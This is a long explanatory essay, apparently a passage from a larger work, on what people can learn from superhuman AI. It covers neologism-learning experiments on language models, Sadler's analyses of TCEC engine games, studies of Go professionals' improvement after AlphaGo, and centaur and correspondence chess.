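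The objection that existing words are enough is harder to answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that ordinary language could probably describe any concept, though at great length, and they defend new words mainly as shorter and easier to combine. That makes new words convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The researchers also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. If the grandmasters did learn something from AlphaZero, they did so without having a name for it, and calling the bishop manoeuvre "concept 23" would not have helped them find it.

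### Teaching new words to language models

So far, the experiments with new words have used language models rather than chess engines. Researchers add one new word to a model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and they train only the new word's numbers until requests containing the word produce the desired kind of answer.

Researchers usually start with a human concept and teach it to the machine. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim taught Gemma, a small Google model, a new word for variety and asked it to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would give a 69% chance. With the word, its guesses became much more varied.

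They also tried the other direction, which is closer to the chess problem. They trained a word on the answers Gemma had rated best, as opposed to those it had rated worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused to give one. This gives a clue to Gemma's own standard of quality, since refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. The effect on its ratings was modest. "Extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, and "extremely not good" ones averaged 3.2.

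Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, took this further by asking the model what its new words meant. They had trained one word to produce single-sentence answers, and among the synonyms Gemma offered was *lack*. That makes little sense to a person, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The examples used in training averaged 1.2 sentences, so *lack* closed 65% of the gap:

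(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 0.65

The word *lack* also worked on Gemini, a larger Google model, where the median length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call it a machine-only synonym. It is one of the clearest examples of a meaning shared by machines but not by people, though the meaning itself turned out to be quite ordinary.

Across seven concepts, including flattery, brevity and deliberately wrong answers, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. Plain English descriptions, which Gemini wrote from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about each word, closed 83%. For three of the seven concepts, the description worked better than the word. The descriptions did worst on a word that made Gemma use *like* more often, closing only 32% of the gap, while the word itself closed all of it. These results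 suggest that ordinary language can usually convey most of what the new words mean, at least for concepts that people already have.

New words were even less necessary in an outside test. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used a different model and trained one word for short answers and another for answers suitable for children. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and an ordinary written instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for children, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%.

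Park and colleagues trained the two words separately, and combining them worked badly. When one request used both, the answers were still fairly short, but the score for suitability for children fell from 69.2% to 23.4%. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three words together, for answers that were short, contained numbers, and were likely according to Gemini. Requests for all three at once scored 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.39 when the researchers gave the model a few examples instead. The evidence that new words combine easily, which is one of the main arguments for them, is mixed.

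None of these experiments tests whether a new word helps a person understand an unfamiliar machine concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a suitable test, using a superhuman chess concept as its example. After a lesson, the person sees new positions and predicts whether each contains the concept. The correct answers can come from the machine, in AlphaZero's case from the concept vector, so nobody has to put the concept into words first. This would test concept learning better than asking for AlphaZero's move, because a general preference for strange moves would not help a player tell one strange plan from another. It would also show whether a new word meant the same thing to different people. If two grandmasters who had learned the word separately sorted the same positions the same way, they could use it to discuss a game, even if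 neither could define it.

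## What can people learn from games between two engines?

Finding a concept inside AlphaZero takes a research team with access to the network, but anyone can study games between engines for free. Chess players have always learned from the games of stronger players. They can't ask an engine what a move was for, as they could a human master, so they have to work it out themselves.

### How an engine championship works

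Many of the best games come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which has run since 2010. Each season ends with a superfinal, a 100-game match between the two best engines. In Season 21, each engine had 120 minutes a game plus 10 seconds a move, according to Lichess' *TCEC Season 21 Superfinal*.

The engines hardly ever choose their own openings. Jeroen Noomen, who compiles the match's opening book, sets the first moves, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. He deliberately picks openings that favour one side. As the African Chess Confederation explained in a report on Season 23, the engines had become so strong that only heavily biased openings could separate them.

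In season 20, Noomen arranged the openings from the most balanced to the most lopsided, so the results show how much this bias affects the number of wins. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that each engine won five of the first 70 games and that the two won 12 of the last 30 between them. The share of games with a winner therefore rose from 14% to 40%.

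Draws have also become rarer. The table in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 81 draws in Season 14 (ended February 2019) and 36 in Season 29 (ended April 2026), when Stockfish beat the newcomer Reckless 59–41. Stronger engines should draw more often, so the openings probably caused the fall.

A single win is therefore hard to interpret. If an opening is lopsided enough, both engines win with the favoured side, which happened seven times with White in Season 17. Those pairs are still instructive because they show how two engines exploit the same advantage. Sadler calculates in *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish won its games in an average of 62 moves and Leela in 134. Stockfish usually attacked the king, while Leela slowly improved its position until the defence collapsed.

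Careful players avoid many of the imposed openings, so most people will never reach the positions that follow. But the games can settle old questions for those who do play these lines. In *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler expects future opening books to cite one pair of games as the refutation of a sharp line in the Sicilian Defence that he had thought was still playable.

### The games that DeepMind published

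In 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten the Chinese champion Ke Jie, DeepMind released 55 games the program had played against itself. The journalist Dawn Chan collected reactions to them for *The Atlantic*, and Eugene Wei quotes several in *Chasm of comprehension*. Shi Yue, a leading Chinese professional, said they were "how I imagine games from far in the future". Jonathan Hop, who reviewed them on YouTube, called them "Go from an alternate dimension". Michael Redmond, who had commentated in Seoul, said that most players gave up on the openings because it was so hard to find a story that fitted AlphaGo's moves.

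These reactions date from the first few months, and professional play changed later. But Redmond's difficulty was partly due to the kind of game he was studying. The strangest moves tended to come early, far from the result, when nothing on the board yet showed whether they worked. In self-play, both sides also judge moves the same way. If AlphaGo overrated an opening move, its opponent probably did too and didn't punish it, so the game can't show whether the move was good.

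AlphaZero's games against Stockfish 8 are better in this respect, because the two programs had little in common. AlphaZero seldom lost, and Sadler and Natasha Regan wrote a book about its play, *Game Changer* (2019). Sadler could also give AlphaZero positions to analyse, which few people could do.

### A grandmaster at work

Sadler has since applied what he learned to the TCEC superfinals. His reports are good evidence of what an expert can learn from such games, because he says when a move surprises him or he doesn't understand it.

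Sadler thought two games from Season 18 were the best of that match. In game 65, Leela had White against Stockfish. In the opening set by Noomen's book, White had already pushed the pawn in front of the king's rook two squares, which normally starts an attack with that rook behind it. Leela castled instead, moving the rook away and leaving the pawn to be captured. Sadler called the idea mind-boggling but could explain it. Capturing the pawn would open a file towards Black's king. Black's bishop would also need two moves to capture the pawn and retreat. And Black had already weakened the dark squares around the king in response to the pawn's advance. A student could look for all three features in another game.

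Seven moves later, Leela played a knight forward instead of winning back a pawn. Neither Stockfish nor AllieStein, a third engine, had predicted this, and Sadler's own copy of Stockfish still ranked the capture higher after six hours. Sadler could explain this move too, as the knight was heading for the dark squares that Black could no longer guard. Leela then gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. It rated the new position at +1.46 and Stockfish rated it at +0.19, but after Black's next move Stockfish's rating rose to +2.41. Sadler could describe White's plan for checkmate, but he needed long engine analysis to show that the most natural defence fails.

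In game 8, Stockfish, playing White, sacrificed two pieces and followed up with a quiet rook move. Sadler says that at a glance he would have assumed White had gone too far. Three moves later, Stockfish put a rook on d6, a move he calls "simply superhuman". Once he had seen the move, he could explain its immediate purpose, which was to attack a knight and, after capturing it, threaten mate on the next move. But he had no general explanation for why Black should be helpless with two extra pieces and all its pieces reasonably active. When he ran engine games from an earlier position, White always won when Stockfish played White. Each of Black's defences failed to a different tactic, which suggests that the sacrifice relied mostly on calculation.

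Game 3 of Season 17 was harder still. Stockfish, playing White, evaluated its position at +1.89, an almost decisive advantage, in a type of position that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had contested in their world championship matches. Grandmaster Peter Heine Nielsen, commentating live, was amazed that the position could simply be bad for Black. Sadler found the finish easy to follow, because a white pawn on h6 created threats of mate. But he admits that he doesn't understand the earlier manoeuvres on the other side of the board, and the evaluation also remained unexplained.

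Sadler also says when a move is bad, which the commentators in Seoul had found difficult by the fourth game. In Season 18, Leela once moved the same bishop eight times in a row while Stockfish prepared an attack, and Sadler says it was simply waiting for Stockfish to pile up its pieces. He has advantages that Redmond lacked in 2016, including two independent evaluations, time to check and a known result. His reports focus on the most striking games, so they can't show what proportion of engine moves a grandmaster understands.

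### An idea that carries over

The clearest lesson Sadler and Regan took from AlphaZero concerns the rook's pawns, the two pawns at the edges of the board. AlphaZero often pushed one of them far up the board, even at the risk of losing it. Sadler describes this as a way to start an attack without giving up much, because the loss of a rook's pawn may not matter for a long time, whereas losing the pawn in front of one's own king matters at once. If the opponent doesn't stop the pawn, it can settle on h6 next to the enemy king and take away the king's escape squares.

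Sadler recognised the idea in one superfinal after another. In *The TCEC14 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he praises Leela for stretching the defence with rook's pawns on both wings. Leela's design closely follows AlphaZero's, so it is not surprising that they share this plan. Stockfish also used it in Season 17, which is better evidence that the plan works, because Stockfish still had its older, handwritten evaluation at the time. In *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler considers game 78 the best of the Season 19 match. A pawn on h6 left Black's king so short of squares in that game that any white rook or queen reaching the back rank would give mate.

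The idea isn't entirely new to people. When Stockfish advanced a rook's pawn early in the first game of that match, Sadler called it a typical neural-network move but noted that he had often played the line himself in the late 1990s, with good results. He seems to have learned from AlphaZero's games to give this familiar concept more weight and to look for it in more positions.

Sadler has also used AlphaZero's ideas to predict how a game would go. In game 96 of Season 17, Leela pushed a rook's pawn on move 4, this time by its own choice. Around move 21, Sadler tweeted that White would exchange pieces, enter Black's position along the c-file and win because Black's rook was stuck on g8. Leela did so over the next 22 moves. A public forecast is better evidence of understanding than an explanation written afterwards, although this is only one case. In the same match, he had thought Leela was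 in danger in a game that it drew comfortably, and had expected Stockfish to do well in an opening where Leela won the pair of games.

Another of Leela's ideas is harder to sum up in a phrase. In game 52 of Season 20, it sacrificed a pawn by playing it to b4, a move that Stockfish had not predicted and that grandmaster Danny Gormally thought no person would consider. Sadler explains that Leela was making Black's pieces passive all over the board. Capturing the pawn drew a knight to b4. White could then exchange on c5 so that a black pawn landed there, on a square that would have suited the knight. On the other side of the board, White's rook's pawn drove a bishop into the corner, behind one of Black's own blocked pawns. Each part of this explanation is familiar to a trained player, but people seem to have missed the combination and the fact that it was worth a pawn.

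### What a map of threats can measure

Sadler's impressions are those of one reader looking at a selection of games. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) compared the style of 1,200 games by grandmasters with that of 1,200 TCEC games by Stockfish and Leela. They measured tension, which chess players feel when many captures are possible and neither side makes them.

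For each position they drew a network of pieces and contested empty squares. They linked two pieces if one could capture the other, or if one defended the other by being able to recapture. They linked a piece to an empty square if it could capture an enemy piece that moved there. They then wrote the network as a table A, with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. The tension is the largest number λ for which

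A x = λ x

has a solution x that isn't all zeros. Mathematicians call this the largest eigenvalue of A.

Suppose White's rook attacks a knight that Black's bishop defends. If we ignore the empty squares, the three pieces form a chain with the knight in the middle, and the tension is √2, or about 1.41. If the rook also attacks the bishop, all three pieces are linked to each other and the tension rises to 2. Tension measures how fast the number of possible routes through the network grows. In the second network every piece offers two ways to continue, so the number of routes doubles with each step, while in the chain it doubles every two steps.

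In both the grandmasters' and the engines' games, tension rose steeply for about 30 half-moves, stayed high until about the 60th and then fell. It peaked higher in the grandmasters' games, which Cerioli and colleagues attribute to memorised openings that lead to crowded, well-studied positions. Once the grandmasters had to rely on their own judgement, they resolved the tension sooner than the engines, which also kept more pieces on the board. Tension per piece was higher in the human games throughout, so some of the engines' higher total tension later in the game comes from having more pieces left.

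Among human players, total tension over a game rose roughly in line with rating and was highest in games with long time limits. But games of random moves also have extremely high tension. Tension drops sharply as soon as the play has even a little purpose, and it recovers only gradually as the player gets stronger. A high score can therefore mean either that a player is handling many threats well or that nobody is paying attention to them, so it doesn't follow that players should keep the tension for as long as they can.

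The choice of games may account for part of the difference. Grandmasters pick their own openings, while Noomen picks most of the engines' openings to produce hard-fought games. Human games also end earlier, so the human averages for the late stages come from an unusual minority of games. Researchers could remove the effect of the openings by having grandmasters and engines play from the same starting positions.

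Even a perfectly fair comparison wouldn't explain any individual move. It could confirm that engines leave captures unresolved for longer, but there are several possible reasons for that. An engine can calculate what will happen if the captures begin, so it has less need to simplify. A person who might overlook something is wise to exchange pieces when ahead. The tension score would be the same whether the grandmasters were misjudging the positions or sensibly allowing for their own mistakes.

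### Reasons that never reach the board

Engine games are hard to learn from mainly because the reason for a move often lies in a line that neither engine played. When a beginner falls into a trap, the game shows how the trap works, but strong engines usually avoid the lines that would show what their opponent was threatening, so readers see only the moves that avoided the threat.

In Game 33 of Season 17, for example, Stockfish had a fierce attack with White, and Leela's best chance was a pawn on its way to becoming a queen. White captured a black pawn on c3. Black could have recaptured with another pawn, which would then have been two squares from promotion. Leela moved a rook instead and soon lost. Someone reading only the moves would surely wonder why it didn't recapture.

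Sadler says that he scratched his head for a while before he understood. If Black recaptures, the following happens:

1. White brings the queen and a pawn towards Black's king, and lets Black promote on c1.
2. White sacrifices the queen on g7, and Black's rook has to take it.
3. White can retake with either of two pawns. The f-pawn seems natural, because it clears the way for a rook to give mate on f8. But Black's new queen pins that rook against White's king, so the mating move would be illegal.
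4. White therefore retakes with the h-pawn. The f-pawn can now advance with check and promote with check on the next move, after which White captures the queen on c1 and wins.

None of these moves appears in the game. By coincidence, the same line later occurred in one of Sadler's own matches between Stockfish and another engine, Fat Fritz, and White won.

Mistakes can reveal such reasons. In game 14 of Season 18, Leela, playing Black, moved a rook from a8 to attack an unimportant pawn. Sadler felt that the move was odd, but he "fell off [his] chair" when Stockfish's evaluation jumped to +3.54. Three moves later, Stockfish began a combination that worked only because the rook no longer protected the back rank. Sadler notes that the combination would have failed if Black had been allowed to pass instead of moving the rook.

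TCEC's rules hide other reasons by ending games early. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), 44% of the games in that superfinal ended under a rule that declares a draw when both engines evaluate the position as level, and another 34% ended when the position appeared in a tablebase. Only 19% ended in mate. Readers have to work out the rest themselves, which can take a long time. In Lichess' *Leela Chess Zero traps Stockfish in the King’s Indian Defense, Simagin variation*, a commentator describes spending nearly ten hours on one game, mostly out of curiosity about the natural, human-looking moves that the engines hadn't played.

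### Three ways to recover them

One way to learn from these games is to read the engines' search logs. TCEC publishes each engine's evaluation and predicted line. In game 9 of Season 19, Stockfish, playing Black, evaluated its position as clearly better until it switched to a different 16th move at the last moment. Its evaluation then fell to roughly equal. The earlier predicted line was still on record, and it showed Sadler that Stockfish had apparently misjudged a knight retreat near the end of the line, after which White can hold the game.

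The log is the most faithful source, but the published part contains only the line the engine rates best. In game 33, the full log might show whether Leela rejected the recapture because its search had found the queen sacrifice or for some other reason. Four moves earlier, Leela still rated the game as nearly level, while Stockfish's evaluation was +3.77. Leela had also not predicted White's previous rook move.

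Another way is to play the rejected move and let engines continue from there. In a 2018 game against AlphaZero, Stockfish 8 captured a rook with a bishop. The natural next move was to retreat the bishop to safety, but Stockfish captured a knight with its other bishop instead. To find out what was wrong with the retreat, Sadler played White against Stockfish from the position after the retreat and only drew. AlphaZero recommended a different queen move for White and gave it an expected score of 77.3%. In Season 20, two engines each played White after the retreat, and both won with AlphaZero's queen move. White's main idea is to sacrifice a bishop in front of Black's king, then line up the queen and rook on the h-file to give mate.

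That explains why the retreat is bad, but probably not why Stockfish 8 avoided it. When Sadler first analysed the line, with the later Stockfish 9, the engine rated Black's position as perfectly defensible until it had searched very deeply. Replaying a move can therefore give a correct reason for it that differs from why the engine chose it.

The results also depend on which engines replay the game. In game 6 of Season 17, Stockfish saved a difficult position with a knight move that Sadler's engines never played in his own matches, despite many chances. Anyone who had relied on those matches would have underrated Black's defence. Replays also often show which side does better without showing why. In game 78 of Season 19, Black was two pawns up and Sadler at first thought the defence had held, but White won the great majority of his replays. He then found that Black could protect the back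 rank only by sending a knight to the edge of the board, which left the king short of a defender.

A weaker opponent helps show what a move threatens, because it will often allow the threat. The slightly weaker engine Stoofvlees did so when Sadler had it defend the position after Leela's queen sacrifice in game 65. Stockfish, playing the attacking side, gave mate on move 33 with the rook and knight placed as Leela's plan required. But a very weak opponent loses to almost anything, so its mistakes may suggest a threat unrelated to the original move. An opponent that finds the obvious defences but misses the last one is probably the most informative.

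A player can also try out the engine's side. Leela often shuffles its pieces for dozens of moves in winning positions, which looks pointless and sometimes leaves it short of time. Sadler played Leela's side of similar endings in fast games against Komodo, another strong engine, and came to think that a fair amount of the shuffling did have a point. Playing out such positions is slower than looking up a line, but it gives the player practice in using the idea.

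### Do engine matches add anything to engine analysis?

Most players use engines to look for mistakes in their own games. This has clear advantages over studying engine matches, because the player is likely to meet the positions again and already has a question, usually why a natural move was wrong. The engine can show how to punish that move. An engine match contains thousands of excellent moves, but they solve problems the player has never considered.

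Matches do add something when two different engines disagree. In game 61 of Season 17, Leela gave up some material to reach a fortress, a defensive position that the opponent can't break into. Stockfish rated the position clearly better or even winning for White, while Leela rated it close to equal. The game was drawn, and Stockfish couldn't beat Fat Fritz from the same position in Sadler's rapid matches either. A player who had analysed the position with Stockfish alone would have got a confident wrong answer. A second engine would have helped, but the match revealed the disagreement without anyone having to suspect it.

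Engine matches also show whether a long plan works against the best available defence. In human games, somebody usually makes a serious mistake before a 30-move plan is complete. Leela's slow wins from pleasant positions are hard to find elsewhere, though a reader may be able to follow only the outline.

Nobody seems to have tested whether students learn more from engine matches than from spending the same time analysing their own games. Most amateurs would probably learn more from their own games. Engine matches are a good source of ideas for someone like Sadler, who already knows the usual explanations, but Sadler nearly always needed further analysis to find out why they worked.

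A game from Season 19 suggests what the matches add to engine analysis. Noomen took an opening from a world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, and both engines, when they had White, exchanged knights on c6, which no human player had done in that position. Sadler had learned as a child that the exchange was a serious mistake, because it strengthens Black's centre and opens a file for Black's rook. Stockfish won its game because Black's king had nowhere safe to go. An engine analysing Karpov and Kasparov's game might well have suggested the same exchange, but a player taught to avoid it could easily have dismissed a small difference in evaluation. That player would find it harder to dismiss a complete game in which the exchange leads to a winning attack.

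## Have human players improved by studying engines?

If people could not understand engine play at all, studying it would not change their own play, or would at most give them moves to repeat from memory. The experiment with four grandmasters was too small to settle this, and Sadler's reports describe what one expert learned. The records of professional Go are much larger. They also allow a comparison of play before and after superhuman programs, because professionals had none to study before 2016 and could run one at home by the end of 2017. Tournament rules forbid using a program during a game, so any improvement has to come from what the players have learned.

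### How much better are the moves?

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, had KataGo grade more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. If KataGo's preferred move would win 54% of the time and the professional's move 51.5%, the professional's move scores 100 minus the 2.5-point difference, or 97.5. By this measure, the quality of play barely changed for 66 years, but rose quickly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong public programs in 2017.

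In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found an improvement of similar size. They graded 749,190 moves played by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019, and compared those made before and after the 2017 public release of Leela, a Go program that shares its name with the chess engine. Before the release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a cut of about 30%. A player who saved that much on each of 30 moves, against an opponent who hadn't improved, would raise an even chance of winning to about 73%.

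Players made fewer moves that lost ten points or more, and their worst mistake in a game became smaller. Younger players improved more than older ones. Players at every level improved, and weaker professionals improved most. Choi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Gaessler and Piezunka on chess computers, which reached Western European players from 1977 and Soviet players from 1989. Those machines mainly helped weaker players who had few people to practise with. The best players were still stronger than the machines and had little to learn from them.

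Both Go studies use an engine to grade moves, so players who don't share its blind spots can be graded unfairly. Choi and colleagues partly answer this worry by showing that moves the engine graded as better were followed by more wins.

### Where the gains lie

Players have improved mainly in the early part of the game. Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, followed Korean professionals through complete games, using about 1.36 million moves from 2014 to 2020. Each player's first 50 moves got better after engines arrived, while the quality of moves 51 to 140 stayed almost the same.

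The later studies have the same limit. Shin and colleagues graded only the first 60 moves of each game, 30 by each player, because the learning seemed to be concentrated there. Choi and colleagues' sample averages 30 moves a game. The evidence in these papers that professionals play better therefore comes mostly from the opening and the early middle game.

Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that later positions are too complicated, and differ too much from game to game, for lessons to carry over. That would fit players memorising moves, since early positions are the ones that recur, but it would also fit players improving their judgement. Neither people nor engines can calculate from the opening to the end of the game, so an engine's advantage there probably depends heavily on how it evaluates positions, and a person may be able to learn some of that. In a complicated fight later on, the advantage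 depends more on calculation, which a person cannot copy.

### Memory or judgement?

Shin and colleagues ran five tests of whether professionals had simply memorised engine moves. All five gave evidence against this, though none ruled out memorisation as a partial explanation.

| What they examined | What they found | What memory could still explain |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, about 60% of the total | Quality still rose after 2016 | The player remembered another engine's choice, or KataGo's second |
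| Moves 21 to 60, by which point 99% of games had left all earlier ones behind | Quality rose in moves 21 to 50 | Familiar corner sequences on an otherwise new board |
| Replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's moves | Quality rose here too | The player had studied how to punish common mistakes |
| New moves that differed from KataGo's first choice | They came earlier in the game than before | As in the first row |
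| New moves, after adding 600,000 engine moves to the record as if they predated 2016 | The trend hardly changed | The player had seen engine lines that were missing from the sample |

The second test is the most impressive but also has the most serious gap. Go players learn hundreds of standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, and can play them correctly even when the board as a whole is new to everyone. A stricter test would use games that begin with a few randomly placed stones, much as Chess960 shuffles the pieces, and compare players who had trained with engines to players who hadn't.

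Even so, Shin and colleagues seem right in their limited conclusion that memorisation can't be the sole cause of the pattern. A player who remembers standard sequences still has to choose one that suits the rest of the board, and a bad choice would lower the player's grades.

Records of moves can't show whether the players know why their moves are better. The strictest of the three tests of understanding requires a person to give a reason that helps in a new position. The Go records are good evidence that something the players learned helps in positions that are at least partly new. They may have learned reasons they could teach to a student, or a feel for good shape from having an engine correct them thousands of times. Choi and colleagues lean towards the second, because AI doesn't yet explain why a choice is better, but repeated feedback lets people adjust their own standards.

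### Did players need to see more than the moves?

Professionals had AlphaGo's games to study for 19 months before Leela Zero, an open-source Go program separate from Leela, came out in October 2017. Until then, they could only discuss the purpose of AlphaGo's moves among themselves. Leela Zero showed them the moves it had considered, its estimate of the winning chances after each, and the continuation it predicted. Shin, Kim and Kim found that the gap between human and engine moves hardly shrank during those 19 months but shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release. They conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning and not just from its moves.

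This display shows reasoning only in a loose sense. It lists moves with percentages, much like a search log, and a player still has to work out why a 52% move is better than a 47% one. The release of Leela Zero also let players enter any position at home, including one from a game they had just lost, and get an answer at once. Some of the improvement after October 2017 may also be a delayed result of studying AlphaGo's games. To separate these causes, a teacher could give one group of students an engine that shows only its chosen move and another group the full display, with the same number of questions for each.

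South Korean military service provides a comparison group. Male professionals serve for 18 to 24 months, mostly confined to base and without a computer powerful enough to run these programs. Shin, Kim and Kim found no lasting improvement among players in the army, while the others improved steadily from late 2017. Soldiers played at most one tournament a month, but that was also true before Leela Zero, so rustiness can't explain the difference by itself. With so few games, a modest improvement among the soldiers could have gone unnoticed. They also missed the conversations in which other professionals shared what they had found, so the comparison shows the effect of the whole new way of studying, including the percentages.

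### New moves and shared habits

Players also departed from known sequences of moves sooner. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not found in any earlier game in the archive. This move normally comes later every year because the archive keeps growing, but after 2016 it suddenly came earlier. The quality of these moves changed too. The scores below are relative to other moves before engines arrived.

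| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The first new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

The first new move in a game used to be clearly worse than the other moves, and now it is nearly as good. This change suggests that professionals have become better at judging ideas without precedent. It gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, that AI can improve decisions "by increasing novelty". Only one of the 60 moves examined in each game is the first new one, so these moves directly account for about 3% of the total improvement. New moves may have helped indirectly, by leading to positions the players handled well. Or the players may have understood openings better and felt free to leave the record sooner. Shin and colleagues list the direction of causation as an open question.

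In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and found that AI advanced knowledge of the game but reduced diversity. Both can happen at once because professionals who consult similar programs will tend to replace old openings with the same new ones.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks at style instead of quality. It adapts the tension score from the chess study of grandmasters and TCEC engines. In the Go version, the network links groups of stones and disputed areas. To find the links, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point, have KataGo predict who will now own each part of the board, and repeat this many times. If the predictions for two groups tend to shift together, the groups are strongly linked, and neither player can settle one without affecting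 the other.

Tension in professional games rose between 1980 and 2026, and is now only slightly below the level in Leela Zero's games. Cerioli and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain the rise, because tension falls as amateurs get stronger. Beginners create a lot of tension by starting fights all over the board and leaving them unsettled.

The title overstates AI's role, since tension began to rise around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect this rise with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. Something else may have started the trend, and AlphaGo may then have strengthened it, since tension peaked between 2016 and 2019. The quality of opening moves stayed flat until 2016, so the earlier rise in tension didn't bring better openings.

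The word "handle" may also overstate how well people play complex positions. In balanced positions, professionals still make more errors as the middle game goes on, while the engines' error rate stays low. Cerioli and colleagues acknowledge that people have learned to enter more complex positions but find them harder to manage than engines do. That agrees with the Korean data, in which the gains disappear after each player's 50th move.

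### AlphaZero's ideas in elite chess

Chess has no equally clear dividing line, because professionals had trained with superhuman engines for years before AlphaZero. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta still treated AlphaZero's arrival as a natural experiment. According to their abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022) reprints, the player with the highest classical rating in history, Magnus Carlsen, learned and adopted new ideas from AlphaZero, and others may have done the same. They describe the result as the first causal evidence that a machine that learns without human examples can add to human ideas.

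The blog post casts doubt on the size of the effect. Besides the advance of the rook's pawn, it lists a queen retreat to the corner of the board and a renewed respect for old openings such as the Queen's Gambit. It argues that these probably don't explain much of Carlsen's unbeaten 2019 season. Carlsen has lost games since, but not because opponents surprised him by moving their queens to the corner. The post estimates that the internet has raised the standard of play far more, by finding talented players and giving them more games.

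That ranking is an informed guess, but the doubt about Carlsen's season is reasonable, because a champion's good year has many causes and we can't separate them by looking at one season. The size of the effect matters less, though, for whether people can use engine ideas. If Carlsen took a plan from AlphaZero's games and used it well against new opponents, at least one person could use the idea, even if it was worth only a few rating points.

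### Does a person still add anything to an engine?

The opposite test is whether a person using an engine plays better than the engine alone. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help, and these teams of people and computers became known as centaurs. The largest freestyle events were eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan (2013) compared 850 performances from these events with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. He graded them all with Stockfish 4, which was newer than any program the teams had used. This avoided a problem in his 2010 version of the study, which he had graded with Rybka 3 even though many of the teams had relied on earlier versions of Rybka.

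Centaurs took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's move, compared with the roughly 50 expected in an even contest. But they did slightly worse than the engines when ranked by the average size of their errors. The engines' best results came from a series of matches with longer thinking times than most freestyle events allowed.

A centaur team could run several programs and play the move that most of them ranked first, which would make its moves more likely to match another program's. The centaurs' lead in matching moves may therefore reflect the use of several engines as much as human judgement. Regan's data show that centaurs were competitive with the engines of 2005 to 2008, but not what the people in the teams contributed.

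Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen held up the centaur, a person working with an engine, as a model for future work. Critics replied that this was complacent, since engines were bound to improve until the person became a liability. By their reckoning, the centaur era lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. Someone of Lee Sedol's strength might have caught AlphaGo's blunder in game 4 in 2016, but would probably have hindered the version that beat Ke Jie in 2017. Some object that board games are too simple to predict the rest of working life. The critics answer that the optimists were happy to generalise from chess while centaurs were winning.

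The freestyle tournaments in Regan's study ended too early to show when the human contribution faded. Correspondence chess, in which players have days or weeks for each move and may use engines, has continued. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes the change from the point of view of Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

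A few years earlier, Edwards could still beat engine users through research. In one game, a 2014 opening book gave only a line in which White castles and keeps an extra pawn. Engines also rated it highly, but the ending is a draw because Black can block the pawn's path. Edwards had found a rook move that leads to a different ending, which White wins. The advantage lay too far ahead for the engines of the time to detect. In another game, from 2017, he prepared a bishop move that seems at first to lose a piece. An engine confirmed the move, but a person had to think of checking it. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, reached the same position a month later and played something else.

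By the world final that began in 2020, even a good long-term plan was not enough to win. Edwards wanted to lure one of Black's pawns down the board in stages and then attack on the other side. The first stages worked, but the next would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows the opponent to claim a draw. He had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. Edwards thinks slow manoeuvring in blocked positions may be the main hope people have left.

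*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, November 2025) put the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at around 98%. Organisers were about to try a system that splits the points for a drawn game 3–1 if one side is ahead in material and 2–2 if material is level. The trial has 13 players and 78 games, so at the usual rate only one or two games would have a winner. Shuffling the starting position, which removes memorised openings, does not necessarily separate the players either. A correspondence final played this way ended in June 2026 after almost four years and needed an extra tie-break (KSzGK, *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final*, 2026).

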